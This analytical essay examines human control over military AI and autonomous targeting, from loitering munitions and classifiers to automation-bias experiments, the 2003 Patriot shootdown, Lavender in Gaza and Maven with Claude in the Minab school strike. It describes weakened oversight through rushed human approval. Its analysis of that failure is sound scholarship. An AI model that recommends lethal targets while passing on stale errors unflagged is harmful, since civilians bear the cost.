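Every form of control set in advance relies on the facts at launch staying true until the strike. Whether they do depends on the type of target and how much time passes. Suppose, for illustration, that ten per cent of requisitioned buses return to civilian use each hour. The chance that a bus is still military *t* hours after the drone last saw soldiers in it is then 0.9 to the power *t*. The commander's information dated from 13.30 and her window closed at 16.00, so by the end *t* was 2.5 and the chance had fallen to about 77 per cent. With a twenty-minute window, it would have been about 92 per cent at the end. For a tank, it would have stayed close to 100 per cent throughout, because tanks are not put to civilian use.

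The calculation supports Wood up to a point. He acknowledges that precautions must increase as release and impact move further apart in time and space, and the figures show that by shortening the window or restricting the targets, a commander can recover much of what she loses. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues that the bounded autonomy of military systems makes meaningful human control over them possible. But she can choose the right window only if she knows the rate of change, which is seldom stable in war. Hepworth and colleagues point out that military machines, unlike most civilian ones, face an opponent who is trying to defeat them. An enemy who learns that the munitions ignore farmland by day will drive tanks through it by day, and one who learns that they target buses may hand the buses back sooner.

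Wood compares the remaining uncertainty to that of a grenade thrown into a building where civilians may be hiding, or a bullet whose target moves while the bullet is in the air. In those cases, circumstances can change for only a few seconds before the weapon strikes. With the commander's munition, they could change for up to two hours, and an army with a drone overhead might well learn of the change but be unable to act on it. This is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to matter, particularly if one thinks that the duty to call off an attack lasts as long as the attack does.

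### When the weapon has learned its categories

The commander knew what "eleven to thirteen metres long" meant in her target profile and could work out that civilian buses would match. Suppose her munition instead had a learned classifier, which is software trained on thousands of labelled pictures to tell a "military bus" from a "civilian bus". Her setting would then be the single phrase "military bus", which sounds more discriminating than the old one.

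Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that researchers trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did so very well, but the researchers found that it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures had stood in snow and the huskies had not. In the same way, the bus classifier might have learned from pictures in which military buses were muddy. It would pass a test on similar pictures, so the commander would set a limit in advance without knowing what it was, and the weapon would strike the village bus after rain.

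Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because people cannot know what rules they will follow. This does not remove the problem in the example, where the classifier stopped learning before the army bought it and always follows the same rule, which nobody chose. Wood also recommends that several kinds of sensor agree before a weapon strikes. This protects against errors that affect one sensor at a time, such as those caused by smoke in front of a camera. But heat, sound and radar sensors could all correctly confirm that the vehicle is a bus without showing whether it is a military one.

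Tracking is more useful here than the idea of extending one's will, because it can be tested experimentally. Testers can show the classifier a husky in snow and a wolf on grass, or a muddy village bus and a clean troop carrier, and check whether its answer depends on the animal or vehicle itself or on the snow or mud. Davidovic's point about purposes also helps to decide what the commander needs to know. She does not need a full account of the software's inner workings, but she should know in which conditions it commonly fails and what kind of pictures it was trained on, so that she can recognise surroundings in which she should not trust it.

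### What an inspector could check

These accounts use "human control" to mean several different properties, and a weapon can have a lot of one and none of another. The table below lists them separately and shows how an inspector might look for each.

| Property | What an inspector could examine | Finding in the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act after launch | Whether a link exists, what the operator can see and how many seconds remain | No link |
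| Limits set in advance | Types and number of targets, area and duration | One strike, eight square kilometres, two hours, any vehicle that matches |
| Responsiveness to the relevant facts | Trials that change one fact at a time | Tells buses from cars, but not soldiers from villagers |
| Understanding | Whether users can predict what the weapon will do in unfamiliar cases | The commander could |
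| Assigned responsibility | Who signed for the launch and what records exist | The commander |

Most of these properties come in degrees. A search window can be longer or shorter, and a classifier can respond to the right feature nine times in ten. Governments should set the threshold for each purpose, because the concept of control does not determine whether a window should last twenty minutes or two hours. Some properties can compensate for others. For example, a munition with a good video link and an alert operator can reasonably search for longer than one without. Assigned responsibility cannot compensate for a lack of the other properties, because it does not reduce the number of civilian vehicles the weapon strikes.

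An inspector could therefore apply a rule that set numbers or categories, such as a maximum search time without a link, a restriction to targets that are military by nature, or a ban on classifiers that have not passed trials like those in the husky example. An inspector could also apply the default that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, because how the weapon works shows whether a human or the machine selects the target. American policy already contains some testable requirements. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires that trained operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system. An inspector cannot measure whether control is "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate" until someone replaces those words with requirements like these.

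Even under a well-written rule, inspectors could not verify some of what matters. Time windows and target lists are software settings, so an army can show an inspector a twenty-minute limit and change it the next day. Wood openly assumes that states act in good faith. Where a rule relies on an operator, an inspector can confirm that the duty officer has a clear picture of the bus, a working link and forty seconds to stop the strike, but not that he will look at the picture, doubt the machine and refuse.

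## How much judgement do people exercise when they work with these systems?

Suppose the duty officer in the bus case has everything a rule could demand: a clear picture of the vehicle, a working link and forty seconds. The software recommends a strike. Whether he studies the picture and refuses depends on how people respond to advice from a machine. Psychologists have studied this for about three decades, mostly outside the armed forces, and their experiments suggest that people often follow bad advice. A fatal accident in 2003 shows that an operator may also have almost no information of his own with which to check the machine's advice.

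### Following, ignoring and not looking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when software labels a bus a troop carrier and an officer confirms the strike although the picture shows villagers at the windows. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no warning came. If the software normally flags civilians but misses the villagers, the officer may never look for them.

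People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. An officer who often overrules his software is therefore not necessarily judging well. One who usually agrees with it may do so because it is usually right, and he is biased only if he relies on it more than its accuracy warrants.

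The standard review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), connects automation bias with complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely than they should. It traces both partly to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

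These findings are a problem for armies, which usually rely on experienced operators, warnings in the manual and a second person to check as safeguards. Citing the same review, Bode adds that people are more likely to defer under the pressure and stress typical of war.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone war, the first with 135 people at a university and the second with 423 people online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

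Each of the twelve rounds went like this:

1. The participant saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians.
2. One of the images came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.
3. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed. It did so at random, which the participants did not know.
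4. The participant answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

Almost all participants kept their answer when the robot agreed, but when it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and their decision about whether to kill in 62 and 67 per cent respectively.

The robot's random disagreement made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72 per cent of initial answers were right, but only 54 per cent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy can fall that far because someone who is initially right 65 per cent of the time, and always switches when the robot disagrees at random, will be right in only 35 per cent of those cases.

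People deferred to the robot equally often whether it was in the room or on a screen. In the online experiment, participants reversed slightly more of their answers when a humanlike robot talked to them (68 per cent) than when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box (65 per cent). Their opinion of the robot's abilities mattered more, and those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Participants also held on to an answer more firmly when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, so they were not simply obeying the robot.

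Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is fair in that the robot had done nothing to earn trust. But the participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. They were also unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, and people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. In that case, the result would apply to advice in general and not especially to machines.

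### When giving way is sensible

Deferring to a machine can be rational and still make the human useless as a safeguard. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 950 are lawful and 50 would hit civilians. An officer who relies only on the picture judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. He will disagree with the software over 40 of the strikes that would hit civilians and 190 of the lawful ones. When he disagrees, the software is therefore right in 190 cases out of 230, or about 83 per cent of the time.

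The officer will be right as often as possible if he always defers to the software, but then all 50 bad strikes go ahead. If he refuses whenever his own view differs, only 10 go ahead, but he also blocks 190 lawful attacks. Which policy is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Humanitarian law settles part of this by requiring a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. An army that praises its officers for agreeing with accurate software teaches them to approve strikes despite their doubts.

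The participants in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot made sense given that belief, but they were mistaken to hold it without evidence. An officer who has never seen his software's error rates for the kind of terrain he faces is in much the same position.

### Nine countries and a military academy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did include a human adviser. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aeroplanes, each partly hidden and shown for seven or ten seconds. An adviser then gave a verdict, which was right or wrong at random,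 and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Some rounds had no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in experience with AI. They combined people's knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI into an index of "background". People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

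The curve is plausible, but its upper end depends on few people, because only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The advice was often right, so changing an answer does not necessarily show automation bias.

Trust also depended on the kind of adviser. People changed their answers more often when told the adviser was well tested. They followed the human most among well-tested advisers, but followed the AI more than the human when neither was well tested. They seem to have assumed that untested software is still better than an untested analyst. People who had done well in the practice rounds changed their answers less.

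Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. They counted how often people in these rounds switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

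| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer after a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer after an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The last two rows, which cover human and AI advisers together, are the most encouraging. The cadets gave much more weight to a tested adviser than to an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group. This supports the suspicion that part of what people call automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on advice from any source.

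The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and useful, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, they did not accept that it is more accurate than humans.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no better at accepting help. Since about half of all advice was correct, this figure would mean that people turned down about nine out of ten correct recommendations. But the study counts advice as rejected whenever the participant did not switch answers, and many participants had probably given the right answer already.

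It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They were much better at the task itself, getting 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing on a question with two possible answers. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common, and the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training is a likely cause but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

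### From a survey to a crew

None of these participants was an operational crew member using familiar equipment. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets. The experiments show that people, including future officers, can be led into avoidable errors, and they show some factors that make this more or less likely. We cannot infer from them how often a trained crew would make such errors.

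The rate for a real crew could be lower, because its members know their equipment, work to procedures and understand that people will die. It could also be higher, because the advice in both sets of experiments was wrong about half the time, and an army would not field software that bad. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen two hundred good recommendations in a row has reason to expect another good one, so he may be less likely to catch a mistake, even though more reliable software makes fewer of them.

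The tasks were also narrow. Deciding whose aeroplane it is resembles the duty of distinction, but an attacker must also weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recounts a situation in Afghanistan described by an American colonel. Taliban fighters are shooting at soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can call in an air strike, approach the building and aim directly at the fighters, or withdraw. This decision has no correct answer to check against a guide, so an experiment that counts wrong answers cannot measure how much software would sway the person making it.

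Both sets of experiments tested only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues note that their participants could not correct anything until they had received advice, so the study could not detect people who failed to act because a machine gave no advice.

### One minute over Kuwait

Evidence from real crews comes mostly from accidents. In one, on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

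The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The range was 25 kilometres, according to the trade magazine FlightGlobal, so nobody could have identified the aircraft by sight at that hour.

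Several things could have told them that the track was a friendly aircraft, and the inquiry explains why each was missing:

| What might have corrected the mistake | Why the crew did not have it |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted challenge | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply |
| A reply to the simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
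| A wider picture of the aircraft nearby | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| A narrower definition of a hostile missile | The computer used criteria broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had |
| A change in the Tornado's flight path | The crew fired before it happened |

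The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

The American investigation found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed their procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, 2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

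It may be unfair to the crew to call this case an example of automation bias, as writers often do. A biased operator neglects information that he has or could easily get, but these operators made the one check open to them, and its result agreed with the computer. If anyone relied too heavily on the machine, it was the people who wrote the broad criteria, trained crews to trust them and allowed a battery to operate without its communications equipment. The crew were in the loop because they approved the launch, but they had little information on which to base a judgement.

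Something similar happened in the Tornado's cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft whose transponders had failed, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. But some power failures produced no warning, so the crew flew home as if nothing was wrong. This looks like an error of omission, except that here too the crew had no other sign of trouble that they could have overlooked.

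A second Patriot shootdown in 2003 killed the pilot Nathan White as he was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, which an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings made easier. Bode's warning about ornamental humans in the loop draws partly on her 2021 study of air defence with Tom Watts. In the Tornado case, "ornamental" describes the position the army put the Patriot crew in better than it describes their effort.

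### How much of the outcome is human?

A law or a contract can record that a human approved a strike, but this does not show how much difference the human made. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that difference using entropy. In information theory, entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

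Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* what finally happens, strike or no strike. The human's share of causal responsibility is then:

share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator of the fraction is the total uncertainty about whether a strike happens, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine advised. The human's share is 0 if we can predict the outcome with certainty from the advice, and 1 if knowing the advice doesn't help us predict it at all.

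Take software that recommends a strike in half of all cases, and an officer who follows it 95 per cent of the time, whichever way it advises. Strikes then happen half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once we know the advice, the outcome matches it with probability 0.95 and departs from it with probability 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits,

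and the officer's share is about 0.29. If he follows the advice 99 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.08. The same calculation for other officers gives these results:

| What the officer does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Follows 99 per cent | 0.08 |
| Follows 95 per cent | 0.29 |
| Follows 80 per cent | 0.72 |
| Ignores the advice and tosses a coin | 1 |
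| Always does the opposite of the advice | 0 |

An officer who decides by tossing a coin gets a perfect score although he exercises no judgement. An officer who always does the opposite of what the software advises scores 0, even though he changes the result every time, because anyone who knows the advice can predict what he will do. A careful officer can also score badly. If he studies every picture and reaches the same conclusion as the software 99 times out of 100, he scores 0.08, the same as an officer who presses the key without looking and accidentally refuses once in a hundred times. The score therefore measures how much influence the human has beyond the machine's, not how well he judges.

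The drone experiment illustrates the same point. Counting agreements and disagreements together, participants in the first experiment ended up with the robot's answer about 79 per cent of the time. If the robot named enemies and civilians equally often, the formula puts the participants' share at roughly 0.75. By this measure they dominated the outcome, even though the robot had led them to make many mistakes.

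The measure also differs from ordinary causal responsibility. If nothing can fire until the duty officer presses a key, his keypress helps to cause every strike, even if his measured share of responsibility is 0. Douer and Meyer describe an average over many future decisions, which is useful for comparing designs but cannot establish who caused the deaths on one particular bus.

### What the model predicts about better machines

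Douer and Meyer then ask what share a perfectly rational operator would have. In their model, the operator and the machine each observe a different, imperfect clue about whether an object is a target, such as its appearance or its radar signature. Each has some ability to tell targets from other objects, and the operator knows how good the machine is at this and weighs its advice accordingly.

The human's share of responsibility depends most on how well the machine can tell targets apart compared with the human. If the machine is more than twice as good, the human's share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times as good it is close to zero. If the machine is only a third as good, the human is almost fully responsible. When both are equally good, the human's share is about 40 to 60 per cent, and when both are equally poor it is 60 to 80 per cent, because the human has little reason to follow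 poor advice.

The Patriot crew are close to an extreme case. They could not see the aircraft and had no wider picture of the airspace, so once the challenge had gone unanswered, they had almost no way to tell for themselves whether it was a Tornado or a missile. Even ideal operators in that position would have contributed almost nothing to the judgement.

Counterintuitively, an operator who weighs mistakes very differently from the designers will rely less on the machine, even when it is much better than the operator. When the machine was three times as good as the human, a large difference in weighting raised the human's share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. So an officer who cares far more about civilian deaths than the software's designers did will have more influence, and probably better grounds for it.

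In the model, an officer who must approve each strike and one who can only veto it have the same share, because both receive the same information. This holds only because the model ignores time. If the officer has ten seconds to decide and doesn't act, the strike goes ahead when he can only veto it, but not when he must approve it. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour does not change over time and that the operator uses all his information perfectly, so its figures are a best case.

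Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. They argue that as machines improve, states will have to choose between leaving the human out and limiting the machines, because keeping a human alongside a highly capable machine only satisfies a regulation. This conclusion is too strong if the human's job is to catch rare errors. In the earlier example, an officer who blocked 40 of 50 bad strikes would have been worth having even though the software was more accurate than he was. Their warning is still fair when people treat the human's presence as proof of human responsibility.

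### Interfaces, training and fewer alerts

Engineers and officers can reply that if people defer to these systems because of bad screens, poor training or too many alerts, armies can fix those problems and restore human judgement. The evidence differs for each remedy.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that interfaces work best when they make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Holbrook and colleagues point to a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which design features that forced people to think analytically reduced over-reliance on an AI that helped them plan healthy meals. Such features might make users deliberate before seeing the advice, or show it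 only on request. But participants in the drone experiments committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most still gave way when the robot's answer differed, so answering first is evidently not enough for people who have little confidence in their answer.

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO hold that human control is meaningful only when the person has enough time and understands the situation. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to think, and reserving control during the operation for last-minute corrections. This is sensible design advice, but they offer it as a framework, not a measured result.

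By October 2024, nearly sixty states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that relies on training to reduce automation bias. The West Point results support this approach, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But they still followed it 8 per cent of the time, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training cannot prevent the bias. That rate would be serious in a unit that handled many wrong recommendations. Training can also make matters worse. The Patriot crew trusted their system, as they had been taught to do. Armies need to teach when a particular system fails, which requires them to find out first and to include false alarms in their exercises.

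Reducing the number of alerts should help, since complacency appears when tasks compete for attention. An officer who receives five recommendations an hour should do better than one who receives fifty. But if the software sends fewer alerts by suppressing doubtful warnings, it replaces errors of commission with errors of omission, because the officer will not investigate what he is never told about. If it sends fewer because it has become more accurate, Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that he will check the remaining alerts less carefully. A light workload also would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, since the crew that fired was dealing with a single urgent track.

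The most promising changes give the operator a separate source of information and time to use it. In the Patriot case, that would have meant supplying the missing codes and communications link, which would not have required the crew to be braver or more sceptical. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, added similar recommendations for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a test of each aircraft's transponder after take-off.

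An armed force could test whether its operators exercise judgement by planting wrong recommendations in exercises, at about the rate expected in service, and counting how many the operators catch. As a complement, Devitt suggests adding questions about responsibility to the structured interviews in which researchers ask operators to reconstruct a difficult decision. The answers might show that an officer who passed the test felt he had no real choice, or that one who failed had never learned what the software could not detect.

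Time is harder to provide, because speed is a main reason for buying these systems, as the American use of targeting software against Iran in 2026 illustrates. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had waited a little longer. But if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed the soldiers in the battery, and they could not tell during that minute whether it was right.

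## What has human approval of machine-suggested targets meant in recent wars?

The Patriot crew had one minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. Armed forces usually choose fixed targets such as depots and headquarters much more slowly, and many people work on each target's file before anyone fires. Software became part of this process in the wars in Gaza and Iran, and officials on the attacking side in both wars said that humans make the decisions. The significance of that assurance depends on what those humans could find out about a target beyond what was on their screens.

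### From data to strike

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes the process from NATO doctrine, from courses and exercises she attended, and from conversations with more than fifty practitioners. NATO divides it into six phases, which overlap in practice. Software can enter at every one:

| Phase | Who decides what | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The force commander turns political guidance into military tasks | Language models that draft courses of action |
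| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff study and check possible targets; the commander approves a ranked list | Tools that search images, label objects, and propose or rank targets |
| 3. Capabilities | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians | Programs that calculate a weapon's effects |
| 4. Assignment | The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units | Planning software that combines targets, weapons and units |
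| 5. Execution | The unit plans the mission, takes precautions and attacks | Guidance and target recognition in the weapon |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge the effects and lawfulness of the strike | Tools that evaluate the damage |

The second phase, which matters most here, includes "vetting", in which staff check that the intelligence is correct and the target still does what they think it does. In "validation", they check whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. Legal, political and other advisers then meet the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each target. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work.

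Control was divided among many people long before AI. When a pilot bombs a building, someone else has already decided that it is a headquarters, and the pilot usually can't check. Ekelhof observes that each decision limits what people further down the chain can do. An army can therefore make or catch a mistake at several stages, and "a human approved the strike" is an incomplete statement. A lawyer who approves an attack on a naval headquarters, for example, has judged that such a headquarters is a lawful target, but has probably taken it on trust that the building is one.

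Requiring many approvals protects civilians only if the reviewers use different information. Suppose five reviewers each miss one in five wrongly identified buildings. If they consult separate sources and make their mistakes independently, all five will miss about one in 3,000. But if they all read the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same buildings, so the fifth approval adds very little protection.

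### Too much to look at

Armies had good reason to want software, because their staff could not keep up with surveillance data or prepare targets fast enough. Ekelhof reports that one person would have needed 24 years to watch the drone video from 2008 alone. Staff could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what came in, and analysts spent about 80 per cent of their time on tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. In the Balkans, in Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State, NATO countries learned that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Staff then have to react to events, with less time to check anything.

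The Pentagon responded in 2017 with Project Maven, whose first task was to automate the processing of drone video. Ekelhof thinks tools like this could increase human control by helping commanders understand their surroundings better. They could also reduce it, because software that selects which images an analyst sees, or labels a figure in them a "combatant", may determine who is targeted before the official approval begins. She complained that diplomats ignored these tools because they were not weapons.

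The case for the software has some merit, because drone video of children outside a building cannot protect them if nobody watches it. But an army may buy software that finds more targets without buying the separate software that finds more reasons to spare them.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used at least two systems in Gaza that suggest targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings, and Lavender marks people. A former intelligence officer described the Gospel as "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation, and it reportedly generated targets almost automatically.

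Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, an investigation that the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war. The passage that Longreads (2024) quotes says that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

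Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets on the list. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when marked people had gone home, often to their families.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, the army answered that its intelligence officers use AI, but that the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Nover noted that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

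The review times and error rates come from anonymous officers' testimony and need not be given the weight of an army's own records. The Guardian's coverage is not fully independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The 20-second figure is one man's description of his own habit, and the sweeping approval belongs to the early part of the war. The army's statement describes its procedures in general terms and does not give a review time.

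The two accounts are compatible, though, because an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves it has still made the decision, and the software has only advised him. If every target took that long, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate held across the list, 3,700 of those targets would be mistakes. Checking that the target is male would catch only mistakes where Lavender had marked a woman, so a man marked because he once shared a telephone with a militant would still pass.

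Analysts working without software also misidentify people, and without their error rate nobody can tell whether Lavender made identification worse. Even if it didn't, on this testimony the officers met the formal requirement for approval while contributing almost nothing to identifying militants. The human judgement that shaped the outcome came earlier, when somebody senior decided that a list with one error in ten was good enough to use without further checks.

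### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 175.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls had separated it from the base since about 2015, and by 2018 satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The American record of the building was about ten years out of date, while the commander's information in the bus case was nearly two hours old when the munition struck.

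The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. They spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released the inquiry, so this too is testimony, although commercial satellite images support the part about the building. They described a series of failures:

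1. The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but logged them in a system that had no connection to that database.
2. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order left less time to finalise them.
3. Staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System, the successor to the video project of 2017. Palantir, an American software company, makes it, and it combines more than 150 kinds of data. The school emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and much of that work now took minutes.
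4. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, expected Maven to flag information that was stale or inconsistent. The officials could not explain why.
5. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one, and the military had also decided not to involve them in planning.

CNN had reported in July that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, for "expediency" (carried by KEYT), which is in some tension with the fourth point. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

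If staff relied on Maven to warn them and it didn't, they trusted the software too much and made an error of omission. If commanders saw a warning and went ahead, the software worked and they overruled it. Both may have happened, since the two accounts concern different systems and probably different people. A rule that a human must approve every target would not have helped in either case, and in the second the human approval was itself the problem.

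### How much of this was the software's doing?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

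The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model, but newspapers differed on Claude's role. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cited sources who said that Maven, paired with Claude, had suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

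The mistake about the school predated both products. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. The software most likely passed on an old error when it ranked the site. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

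An army without Maven could have bombed the school. In August 2021, American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. But when software speeds up the preparation of targets and people review recent photographs no faster, the share of targets that anyone has checked recently falls. The Post's sources thought that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the campaign.

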